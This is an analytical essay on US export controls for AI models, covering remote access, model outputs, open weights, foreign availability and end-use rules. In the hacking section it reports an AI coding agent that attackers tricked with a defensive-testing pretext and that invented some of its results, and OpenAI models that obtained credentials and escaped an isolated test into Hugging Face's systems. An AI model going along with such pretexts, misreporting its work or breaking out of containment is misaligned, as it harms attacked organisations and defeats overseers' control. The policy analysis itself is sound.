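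However, distillation takes many answers. Suppose a laboratory needs a billion tokens of output. Someone who reads 5,000 tokens a day would take nearly 550 years to collect that many, while 10,000 accounts, each collecting 100,000 tokens a day, would finish in one day. So the argument supports limits on volume, checks for coordinated accounts and perhaps a licence for very large foreign customers, but not treating a single request from a foreign user as the transfer of a model.

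The government's policy argument is stronger than its legal one. A hostile intelligence service may not care whether it owns the weights if it can use the model to attack networks. The concept of a release is meant to protect knowledge, so it does not cover someone who benefits from a capability without learning how it works. That may be a gap in the law, but that does not mean BIS can fill it by letter.

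Treasury's sanctions powers come closer to covering services. Its sanctions on Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) already cover certain cloud-based services. But according to Harvard Law Review, the government probably could not simply transfer this approach to export controls, which rest on a different statute. IEEPA also bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and the sanctions rules have no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

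### Outputs as controlled technology

Another theory treats some of a model's outputs as the export, which avoids the question of access. If a model gives a foreign user detailed instructions for making a controlled radar part, the user has received information. Just Security argues that the law already covers this case, because both the EAR and the State Department's arms export rules define controlled information by its content. A model's drawing of the part would therefore have the same status as an engineer's.

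The Law Reform Institute tested whether AI models would produce information that needs an export licence. Working with an expert who used to classify items for the State Department's arms control office, it asked publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories of weapons and military equipment. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably need a licence. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to get around the safeguards. They did not build anything from the answers, so the test did not show whether the information was accurate enough to work.

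Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answer about hacking could count as technology if it contains information needed to develop or use controlled equipment or software for cyberattacks. This fits the definition more naturally than calling the whole model technology. However, Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick did not rely on it. He named the models, not any category of answer, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers might help someone make. BIS has also said that potential access is not a release, and answers the model has not yet given are only potential access.

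A control on outputs would be very hard to obey. An expert may need hours to decide whether a technical document is controlled and whether it falls under the exclusion for published information, while a model answers in seconds. The result also depends on the user's nationality and location, which users can lie about. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. According to Just Security, civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company might be responsible even if a user had tricked its model into answering.

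Just Security recommends concentrating on the most sensitive technologies rather than demanding perfect compliance in every technical field. It suggests technology control plans for a laboratory's foreign staff, which universities and defence companies already use. The plans would include logs of employees' queries to internal models, personnel screening and regular audits.

The output theory, applied carefully, would lead to a narrower rule than the June order. A provider could refuse or filter the dangerous answers and keep serving other customers. Rozenshtein concludes that the case for a total ban based on certain outputs depends on how well the provider's filters work. The government can argue that blocking all foreign access is the only safe option if the filters often fail, but it has little reason to cut off users such as a translator in Madrid if the filters mostly work.

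### Congress, the courts and the November rule

The House of Representatives voted to settle part of this dispute when it passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it there in August. A Senate version, introduced in December 2025, went to the same committee.

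U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition would cover a foreign engineer in San Francisco who uses a model on a server in Virginia, as well as a customer overseas. It includes negligent access, so a provider that never checked its customers could presumably be in violation. The Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about the risk behind any planned regulation, how the regulation would address it and its possible economic effects, but would not need their approval.

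Critics of the June order argue that the House would have had no reason to pass the bill if BIS already had power over remote access. This inference is sensible but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt, and a vote in one chamber doesn't change the law. The bill adds remote access to many parts of ECRA but doesn't amend section 4817, the emerging-technology provision. Commerce would gain a general power to regulate remote access, but whether section 4817 covers it would still be open to dispute. The bill also doesn't specify which models are dangerous.

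The courts have not settled the matter either. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed the shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business. The company asked the court to cancel the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA.

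Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on whether access is an export. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said that companies building on American AI would face "the same threat of arbitrary disruption" until policymakers set clear rules, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from her firm, Spencer Fane. Anthropic had the most at stake but negotiated instead of suing, which was probably the fastest way to get its products back but left the government's legal theory untested.

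BIS has since used chip controls to regulate one kind of remote access. Under its rule of 19 November 2026, a company needs a licence to ship or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster explains that a data centre that bought its chips for permitted customers may also need a licence before it starts providing significant computing power to Chinese ones. BIS measures the threshold for significant computing power in total processing performance, a standard measure of chip power, and adds together facilities that work as one.

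This rule applies the control to the chips and does not treat renting time on them as an export, which makes it more cautious than the June order. BIS (2026) described the rule's aim as stopping companies from avoiding existing chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule would make it harder for a Chinese company to train a model on rented American chips, but would not stop that company from using an American model through an ordinary account.

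### Naming a model instead of defining it

The June order avoided the problem of definition by naming two products. There is a reasonable case for this in an emergency. Officials believed that a model already available to the public could help foreign intelligence services, and the classified test under Executive Order 14409 was not due until August. Writing a general rule might have taken months. The fear had some basis, since Anthropic has described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The letter also made clear which models it covered, and Lutnick could withdraw it as quickly as he had imposed it. A Commerce spokesman, Benno Kass, defended the department's work by noting that it had reached the partial release in just two weeks.

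But control by name, like any is-informed letter, leaves other developers unable to tell where the limit is. The four members of Congress asked whether the dangerous ability was unique to Anthropic's models, whether officials had tested other models against the same standard, and what would lead them to lift the restriction. A published definition would have answered most of these questions in advance. OpenAI had no public standard to consult when the government asked it to limit the first release of GPT-5.6.

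Names also make it hard to tell a technical judgment from a political one. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. R Street complains that officials restricted Anthropic but not OpenAI, although GPT-5.5 had the same weakness. This doesn't prove retaliation, since Sacks gave a security reason and the request to OpenAI suggests officials were worried about more than one company. But if the Commerce Department had published a test, outsiders could have checked whether it treated similar models alike.

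A name identifies a model precisely only until the model changes. If a developer trains an improved version and sells it under a new name, officials have to write again or argue that it is still the same model. A customer's fine-tuned version raises the same difficulty. The order avoided one such problem by naming both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are built on the same core model. A restriction on Mythos 5 alone would have missed Fable 5.

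A letter could still be a useful stopgap if a general rule followed soon after. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish them under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Developers would then have a common standard while officials worked on a permanent one. BIS did something similar with chips after its 2022 letter to Nvidia, but it has moved away from a general rule for AI models by deleting ECCN 4E091.

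## Published and foreign models as limits on control

Even a precise definition can restrict nothing. Once a developer has posted a model's weights online, American export law mostly stops applying to those weights. If a Chinese company has posted equally capable weights, a licence requirement for the American model only affects whose model a foreign user runs. These limits apply whether officials define the target by compute, capability or name.

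### Published weights

Section 734.7 of the EAR treats unclassified technology or software as "published" when its owner has made it available to the public without restricting its further spread. Posting it on a public website is enough. As National Law Review notes, published software and technology are not subject to the EAR, which is why ECCN 4E091 did not cover open-weight models.

WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) points out that the developer's licence terms can decide whether weights count as published. Weights released under the MIT licence clearly count, because it lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the files. If a developer approves each download and forbids users to pass the files on, the weights may not legally count as published, even if thousands of people have a copy.

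The exclusion also covers only what the developer published. If an American company downloads an open model and fine-tunes it privately, the new weights are unpublished, and a rule could require a licence to send them abroad.

BIS has made exceptions before to the EAR's exclusion of published software. Published encryption software can stay under the EAR until its publisher meets certain conditions, and BIS could try something similar for model weights. Just Security objects that controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about domestic misuse. An exception would also come too late for models people have already downloaded.

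### Judging foreign availability

Foreign availability is the extent to which a buyer can get a comparable item from outside the controlling country. Congress said in ECRA's policy statement that unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources are generally less effective. The formal test, in Part 768 of the EAR, is whether an item of comparable quality is available in fact to a country, from a non-American source, in sufficient quantities to make the American control ineffective.

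Quantity is hardly an issue for published weights, because they are so easy to copy. Quality is much harder to judge. Under Part 768, officials compare items by function, performance and other attributes relevant to the purpose of the control, so officials worried about hacking should compare the models' hacking ability and ignore how well they write contracts.

A finding of foreign availability should name the specific ability it covers, because even "hacking" is too broad. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 fell far behind the best American models at attacking browser software, but it took over a simulated company network once in ten attempts. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes from those tests that closed models are no longer the only ones able to break into a weakly defended network by themselves. Attackers therefore already have a partial substitute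 for the American models when the target is a small company, but not a good one for finding a new way into Chrome.

The gap can be measured in months as well as in test scores. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports the AI Security Institute's July estimate that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. He also notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. If L is this lag, and officials impose a control d months after a closed model's release, then:

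Delay gained = L − d, at most

Officials restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, so they could have gained nearly the whole lag. If they had first spent five months writing a rule, they could have gained two months at best. An ordinary 90-day licensing review would also keep the model from an allied hospital for about half the time that the control could make a difference.

The size of the lag depends on which closed models officials use for comparison. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that the leading laboratories' internal models are far ahead of open ones and that the gap is probably widening. He works for a company that serves open models, which gives him a reason to play down their danger. Woodward and Rogoyski call the cyber gap "real but narrowing". Both could be right, because danielms describes unreleased models and their ability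 to do AI research, while Woodward and Rogoyski compare models that customers can use. The case for guarding weights is therefore strongest before release, when a thief or a foreign partner would get a model with no public equivalent.

Officials also need to know whether the substitute is independent of American technology. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale, using export-controlled Nvidia servers. If he meant Fable 5, which had been on general sale for only about 18 days when Moonshot released K3, Moonshot must have either copied it very quickly or used its outputs to improve a model already well advanced. If Kratsios is right, better enforcement might delay K3's successor, but it would make no difference to anyone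 who already has K3.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the reversal of the June order showed how hard it was to sustain a restriction while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do what had alarmed officials supports this argument. But Lutnick lifted the order after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, so it is unclear whether the availability of substitutes was the reason.

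### Whether Chinese companies will keep publishing

Foreign availability could also shrink. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that President Xi Jinping's July speech encouraged open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

In October, China proposed export controls of its own. Announcement No. 48 (2026), from the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry, would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The public could comment until 15 November. Until the revised list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer or license the listed technologies abroad.

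Some of the Chinese categories describe what a technology does. In its published answers to journalists (2026), MOFCOM said the draft would prohibit exports of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. On remote access, the ministry took the opposite view from the one behind the June order. It said foreign customers' use of a restricted model through an app or a programming interface would not count as a technology export, but installing the model on servers abroad would.

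The draft is lenient towards open models. It excludes technology that is already public, and new open-source releases would get automatic licences almost as soon as the developer applied. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing.

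For now, Chinese policy favours publication, but Beijing is also building a procedure that it could use to stop a release by replacing automatic licences with ordinary ones. An American finding of foreign availability should last for the abilities of today's open models, because these will stay available whatever Beijing decides. The finding should be open to revision for new abilities, since next year's models may not be available.

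Agreement among governments could also reduce the supply, but SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, finds that how multilateral export control standards apply to AI models is open to interpretation.

### What officials can still control

The export lawyer Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, which are steps that users or developers cannot easily avoid. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall weights after their release.

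Khawam's principle can be applied to each place where officials might step in:

| Point of control | Effect once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Licence to export the weights | None on copies that people already have |
| Identity checks and account closures | None on users who run their own copy |
| Built-in safeguards | Weak, because users can often remove them |
| Chips and rented computing power | Can limit how many copies a user runs, and slow the training of successors |
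| Mass collection of a closed model's answers | Blocking it can slow the next open model |
| Private improvements to an open model | Can still need a licence |
| Technical help for a dangerous project | Can still need a licence, even if the model does not |

Chips are probably the most useful of these for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes and would alone fill the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. An intelligence agency running thousands of copies would need a data centre, but a small gang could rent enough chips for one copy, and some open models run on a personal device. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that developers increasingly improve models through more efficient methods instead of more computing power, which weakens control over chips over time.

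Anthropic has proposed similar controls, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026): tighter chip controls, action against large-scale copying of models, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful ones. The firm finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit if open ones became harder to release.

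Testing a model before publication is the last chance to keep a dangerous ability from spreading, but US officials can require it only of developers under their authority. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, notes that the government's voluntary review apparently excludes even American open models, such as those from Meta and Reflection AI.

Some officials would prefer to act against the Chinese models themselves. Sharma (2026) reports in Lawfare that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described sanctions as "on the table", and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models. Sanctions could discourage American companies from hosting Kimi or GLM, which might protect American data, but a hostile government would still have the weights.

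### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried to control freely copied software before. In the early 1990s, the State Department treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could generally export mass-market programs only if the secret key was no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper must try, so a 128-bit key is about 3 × 10^26 times harder to guess than a 40-bit one.

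Foreign programmers did not need permission to write stronger encryption programs. By June 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The Commerce Department took over most encryption controls in 1996 and relaxed them substantially in January 2000. One change let programmers post encryption source code online once they had notified the government.

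The controls were also vulnerable in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and officials told him that he needed a licence to publish it. He sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled for him two to one in May 1999. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before more judges, but Commerce changed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became binding precedent. In 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left room for the government to justify its rules on national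 security grounds.

AI model weights, like encryption programs, are files that people can copy for free. In both cases, American companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign rivals while dangerous users went elsewhere.

The comparison with encryption fails because the two technologies differ in the resources they need, the value of a delay and their purpose. One student could write the encryption program Snuffle, and any office computer could run it, so encryption had no chokepoint like the data centres that train and run large AI models. A foreign encryption product with a long enough key was also a full substitute, because an eavesdropper could not break either product. An AI model that is six months behind may miss software flaws that the leading one finds, so a six-month delay is worth more with AI than it was with encryption. Strong encryption mainly protects its users,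 while a model that finds software flaws can help an attacker as much as a defender.

### Are weights speech?

Bernstein's argument is harder to make for weights. In an earlier article, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), Rozenshtein argued that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. A cryptographer can learn how Snuffle works by reading its source code, but nobody can learn much by reading 2.8 trillion numbers.

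Another Lawfare article reaches a similar conclusion based on the government's purpose. A limit on sending weights targets what the weights do, and courts have upheld such limits even for source code. An opposing piece in Lawfare argues that language models model expressive activity and have a clear claim to be "pure speech". If so, courts would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn.

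Salib's *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) takes a position between these two. A model can produce ideas that neither its developer nor its user has thought of or endorsed, so Salib denies that its outputs are anyone's protected speech. But the First Amendment still applies, though less strictly, when the government burdens speech by regulating the tools people use for it. Under this approach, a court would probably be more willing to accept a narrow rule on the weights of models with a dangerous ability than a ban on publishing any large model.

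Under current law, the functional argument looks stronger for weights than for the papers and code that a developer publishes with them, because the papers and code explain ideas to other people.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime for them should include First Amendment protections either way. This is sensible, because a court could otherwise strike down the whole regime years after companies had organised their work around it.

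The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion is a good guide to which protections matter. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that an application sent to the President had no deadline, and that a rejected applicant could not go to court. Meeting these objections would require written grounds for refusal, a short and firm deadline at every stage, and quick review by a judge in which the government must prove its case. ECRA would need changes to provide this, because the President still has no deadline and Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual form of court review. Judges would also need a way to examine classified test results.

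### Is a delay of months worth having?

The argument that control is futile is persuasive when an available substitute is good enough for the feared use. If an open model can already break into a badly defended clinic, denying foreigners a better model does little to protect the clinic. The control still does harm, including lost sales and trust. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries that depend on American AI to hedge with open-weight models, so a sudden restriction can increase demand for the substitutes that undermine it.

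The argument for delay is better where no open model has the ability yet. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) argues that good controls slow China's development of frontier AI and give the United States time to strengthen enforcement and deploy its own AI faster. Wessner (2026) agrees in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that chip controls can delay China, but not that they can secure lasting American leadership. Just Security likewise argues that export controls "may buy time" but no longer determine who leads in AI.

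The value of the delay depends on how people use it. Suppose a new model can exploit a certain set of software flaws, and defenders with access to the same model fix 20 per cent of the remaining flaws each month. After four months, 41 per cent are left. After seven months, the upper end of the AI Security Institute's estimate, 21 per cent are left, so defenders would have removed about four-fifths of the danger before an equivalent open model appeared. If they fix only 5 per cent a month, 70 per cent of the flaws remain after seven months.

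This benefit requires defenders to have the model while attackers do not. The June order temporarily worked against this by cutting off allied defenders too. A control meant to gain time should give vetted defenders, including foreign ones, access from the first day.

The control should also end when the delay does. BIS could test the leading open models every three months for the specific ability that justified the control, and lift the licence requirement once one of them had that ability, unless officials could show that the remaining difference still mattered. Exporters would then know which ability was controlled and what would end the restriction.

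## Which uses count as national security threats

A control on a model applies whether the recipient wants it for translation or for spying. A government could instead require a licence only when the recipient will use the model for a dangerous purpose. Exporters can follow such a rule only if officials have specified which uses are dangerous, and American law already lists several.

### The uses already in American law

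Part 744 of the EAR contains most of the American end-use and end-user controls. Five of its provisions matter most for AI:

| Provision | Use or user | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| § 744.2 | Nuclear explosives, and nuclear work outside international safeguards | Most countries |
| § 744.3 | Rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 km, and any that deliver weapons of mass destruction | Listed countries for the long-range systems, almost anywhere for the rest |
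| § 744.4 | Chemical and biological weapons | Every country |
| § 744.21 | Military uses and users | A short list that includes China and Russia |
| § 744.22 | Military intelligence | A short list that includes China and Russia |

Officials wrote the oldest of these controls with pumps and machine tools in mind, but they also cover software and technology. A company would need a licence to send an unpublished chemistry model to what it knew was a nerve-agent programme, regardless of the model's training compute or test scores.

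BIS defines military end use to include anything that supports the operation, repair or production of military equipment, so a model that schedules tank maintenance would qualify. But for China, § 744.21 applies only to items on a special list, which leaves out most ordinary software. Section 744.22 covers every item subject to the EAR, but only for work that supports the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces. Lutnick used this provision against Anthropic in June 2026.

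Another provision, § 744.6, restricts what Americans do as well as what they ship. An American engineer may need a licence to help a foreign missile programme fine-tune a model that anyone can download.

Part 744 has no general entry for hacking, mass surveillance or disinformation, but BIS describes a hostile cyber use in a licence exception for security tools. Exporters lose the exception if they know someone will use the tool to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system without its owner's authorisation. Authorisation is a sensible dividing line because security testers and attackers may use the same program.

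BIS applied the older categories to AI on 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule. In a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, it warned that such training could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China, Macau and other places under an American arms embargo. A supplier might need a licence to send advanced chips to a cloud company, even in a friendly country, if it knew the company would train a model for a Chinese customer that was intended for one of those uses. A cloud company that already had the chips might need a licence to start such work, and so might an American who helped with it.

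### What an exporter has to know

Under the EAR, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, but BIS gives no percentage for "high". This matters when an exporter has to guess at a use several steps away.

Under the May 2025 statement, a chip seller had to infer in turn whether a customer would train a model, whom the model was for, and how it would be used. Suppose the seller sees an 80 per cent chance that the customer will train a model rather than just run one. If the customer does train one, the seller sees a 50 per cent chance that it is for a Chinese military body, and if it is, a 50 per cent chance that this body will use it for intelligence. The chance of a prohibited use is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. Most people would find that sale worrying, but it is hard to call 20 per cent a high probability.

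BIS tells exporters that they need not check a customer's statements unless they see a warning sign, or "red flag". It listed some for chip sellers in May 2025. According to the Japanese company TIMEWELL, they included an unclear installation site, doubts about whether the customer runs a data centre, an uncertain parent company, and material differences between a company's English and non-English websites. These signs help a seller work out who the customer is and where the chips are going, but they reveal very little about what a model will do once trained.

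### Weapons of mass destruction and hacking

Officials' lists of threatening AI uses have changed over time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justified chip controls by citing weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips left out surveillance and gave as examples more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disruption, "algorithmic theft, and weaponized disinformation". These lists explain why officials wanted a rule, but an exporter also needs to know how to tell each harmful use from similar harmless ones.

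Weapons of mass destruction are the least controversial entry, since treaties ban chemical and biological weapons and almost no legitimate customer needs to design one. A model could explain a difficult step to a beginner or suggest new agents to an expert. In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, reported that they had changed their molecule-designing model to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX, though the scientists did not make any of them.

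General models also know a lot of relevant biology. In a 2025 test of practical virology, experts scored about 22 per cent on questions chosen for their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent. People disagree about how much this knowledge helps someone who still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. Vaccine researchers ask many of the same questions, so a rule would have to restrict work on a weapon without restricting the study of viruses.

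The evidence on hacking includes a real attack. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the operators built software around Anthropic's coding agent and tricked it by presenting the work as defensive security testing. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. It looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen data.

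Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The group mostly used unsophisticated open-source tools, and the agent invented some of its results, so the operators had to check them. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is Anthropic's own estimate. But the campaign had real victims, which makes it much better evidence of a threatening use than a test score. CyberScoop has since reported that Google blames Russian-speaking hackers for what it calls the first fully automated AI cyberattack.

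Such attacks are also cheap. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that a full attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about £65, and that the best model completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model from 18 months earlier. It added that the models were fairly easy to detect.

Few people dispute that an unauthorised attack on a power grid is a national security threat. But attack is hard to tell from defence, because a defender also has to find a flaw before fixing it. In 2025, spies exploited this by posing as defenders. The legal difference is whether the system's owner authorised the work, but an AI provider usually sees only the customer's claim that the owner did.

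A rule about users' purposes would also miss accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its own models with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. Woodward and Rogoyski blame people for disabling the safeguards and isolating the test poorly. Better containment would have prevented the break-in, but an end-use licence would not have, because no foreign buyer had lied about their purpose.

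### Military and intelligence uses

AI can recognise a target and steer a drone towards it after the operator loses the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that such guidance had raised the hit rate of Ukrainian attack drones from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need about 13 drones to score ten hits, down from about 67.

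This is clearly a military use, and the United States supports the army involved. Whether autonomous targeting is a threat depends on who does it, which is why § 744.21 applies only to named countries. People who want to ban such weapons would object to that approach because it allows the technology and restricts only who gets it. But an export office can apply it, because identifying a country is easier than determining how autonomous a weapon is.

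Intelligence analysis is harder to distinguish from civilian work. A model can translate intercepted messages, summarise thousands of reports or detect a change in a ship's usual movements, but banks and newspapers also need translations and summaries. Massey lists intelligence activities first in his survey of the threats from foundation models, but it is hard to describe them in terms that don't also cover ordinary office work.

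The best-known case involves Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from two institutions under the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early 13-billion-parameter version. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions. They claimed that it outperformed some models roughly 90 per cent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this.

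The case shows military interest in an American model more clearly than it shows harm. The researchers did not say whether any unit had put ChatBIT into service, and 100,000 records is very little training data. Meta's terms prohibited military and espionage uses, and the company called this use unauthorised, but it could not enforce those terms against people who already had the weights. The EAR probably did not help either, because Meta had published the weights.

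Section 744.22 depends on which organisation benefits from intelligence analysis, so it does not need to define the term. This approach would have worked well for ChatBIT, whose makers listed their names and employers on a published paper, but it works badly for a front company with a rented office and a new email address.

### Surveillance and disinformation

Mass surveillance systems combine cameras, phone records and police files to find people officials want to watch or detain. According to leaked Chinese documents that journalists published in 2019, a police data platform in Xinjiang flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64 per cent) to internment camps, which they called "education and training". In October 2019, BIS added 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List over the repression in Xinjiang,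 including the camera maker Hikvision and the face-recognition company SenseTime.

When a foreign government uses AI for repression, the harm is severe and well documented. The argument against calling it a national security threat is that the victims are mainly that government's own citizens. Congress counts protecting human rights among the foreign policy purposes of export controls, so BIS can act without broadening the definition of national security. Naming human rights as the reason would be clearer, because the suitable test would then be the risk of repression rather than the danger to American forces.

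Since 2021, European Union law has required exporters to get a licence for an unlisted cyber-surveillance item if their government tells them that a buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. Exporters must also report any such intention that their own checks reveal. But the rule covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance, so a general-purpose model that can search a million messages for dissidents would probably fall outside it.

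Disinformation is the most disputed candidate. A model can write persuasive falsehoods cheaply, in many languages and voices. In an experiment with about 8,200 Americans, researchers from Georgetown and Stanford found that 24 per cent of people who had read no article agreed with certain propaganda claims, compared with 47 per cent of those who read real propaganda articles and 44 per cent of those who read articles written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. However, in May 2024 OpenAI described five covert influence operations that had used its models and said that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result.

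A sincere activist and a foreign agent can also publish the same paragraph, so a rule would have to depend on who paid for it and whether they hid that. BIS's category of "weaponized disinformation" includes neither criterion. It may be useful for sanctions against a known propaganda office, but an AI company could not use it to decide which requests to refuse without judging the truth and motives of political writing.

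### The geospatial software rule

BIS has once defined an AI product by listing what it does. In January 2020 it placed software for analysing satellite and aerial images in the 0Y521 series, the holding category for items without a permanent entry. The rule covered software that someone had "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network, then the standard kind for recognising images, on this task. The software also had to do all of the following:

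- give the user a graphical interface for marking examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house, and examples of other things
- standardise the scale, colour and rotation of the examples that show the object
- train the network on both sets of examples
- use the trained network to find the object in other images by matching rotational patterns

An exporter needed a licence for every country except Canada. The definition was easy to apply because an engineer could compare it with the product without knowing anything about the buyer.

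The rule was also easy to avoid. A program with typed commands and no graphical interface would have lacked one of the four functions. In October 2020, nine months after the rule took effect, Google researchers described an image-recognition network that did not rely on convolution. At the same time, the rule was too broad, since a company needed the same licence to sell qualifying software for counting barns as for finding missile launchers.

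The 0Y521 series helps guard against outdated definitions by limiting each entry to one year. Unless officials renew the entry or move the item to a permanent place on the list, the item becomes EAR99. BIS renewed the geospatial entry in January 2021 and January 2022, extending it to January 2023. A current general model that can recognise vehicles in a satellite photograph would not meet the geospatial entry's definition, because nobody specially designed it for that purpose.

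### The exemption for recommender systems

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted "commercial recommender systems" from its rule on remote access, which restricts chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies. These systems predict what a person will want to buy, watch or read next. BIS gives those of online retailers and social media companies as examples, and reasons that their functions "do not pose the same national security threat".

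The control applies to computing power above 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H200 chips, at about 15,800 units each. At the training speed assumed earlier (4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip), 760 chips would need about ten years to reach 10^26 operations, but only about four months to train a model like the one behind DeepSeek-R1. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a fairly capable model below the threshold without anyone having to ask about its purpose.

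Although BIS calls this an end-use control, a data centre mostly has to find out where its customer's parent company is based and how many chips the customer uses. These facts are much easier to check than whether the customer plans to design weapons. BIS reviews the licence applications case by case, so officials can still consider a customer's purpose. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on remote access without entirely reversing it.

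The recommender exemption is the part that depends on use, and it will probably be the hardest to enforce. A Chinese shopping company could rent 5,000 chips for recommendations and train a language model on them at night. Model size alone would not reveal the switch, because recommenders can also be very large. In 2024, Meta researchers described one with 1.5 trillion parameters and a design borrowed from language models. An operator might notice unusual patterns in how the chips exchange data, but only if it was looking for them and the contract allowed it to.

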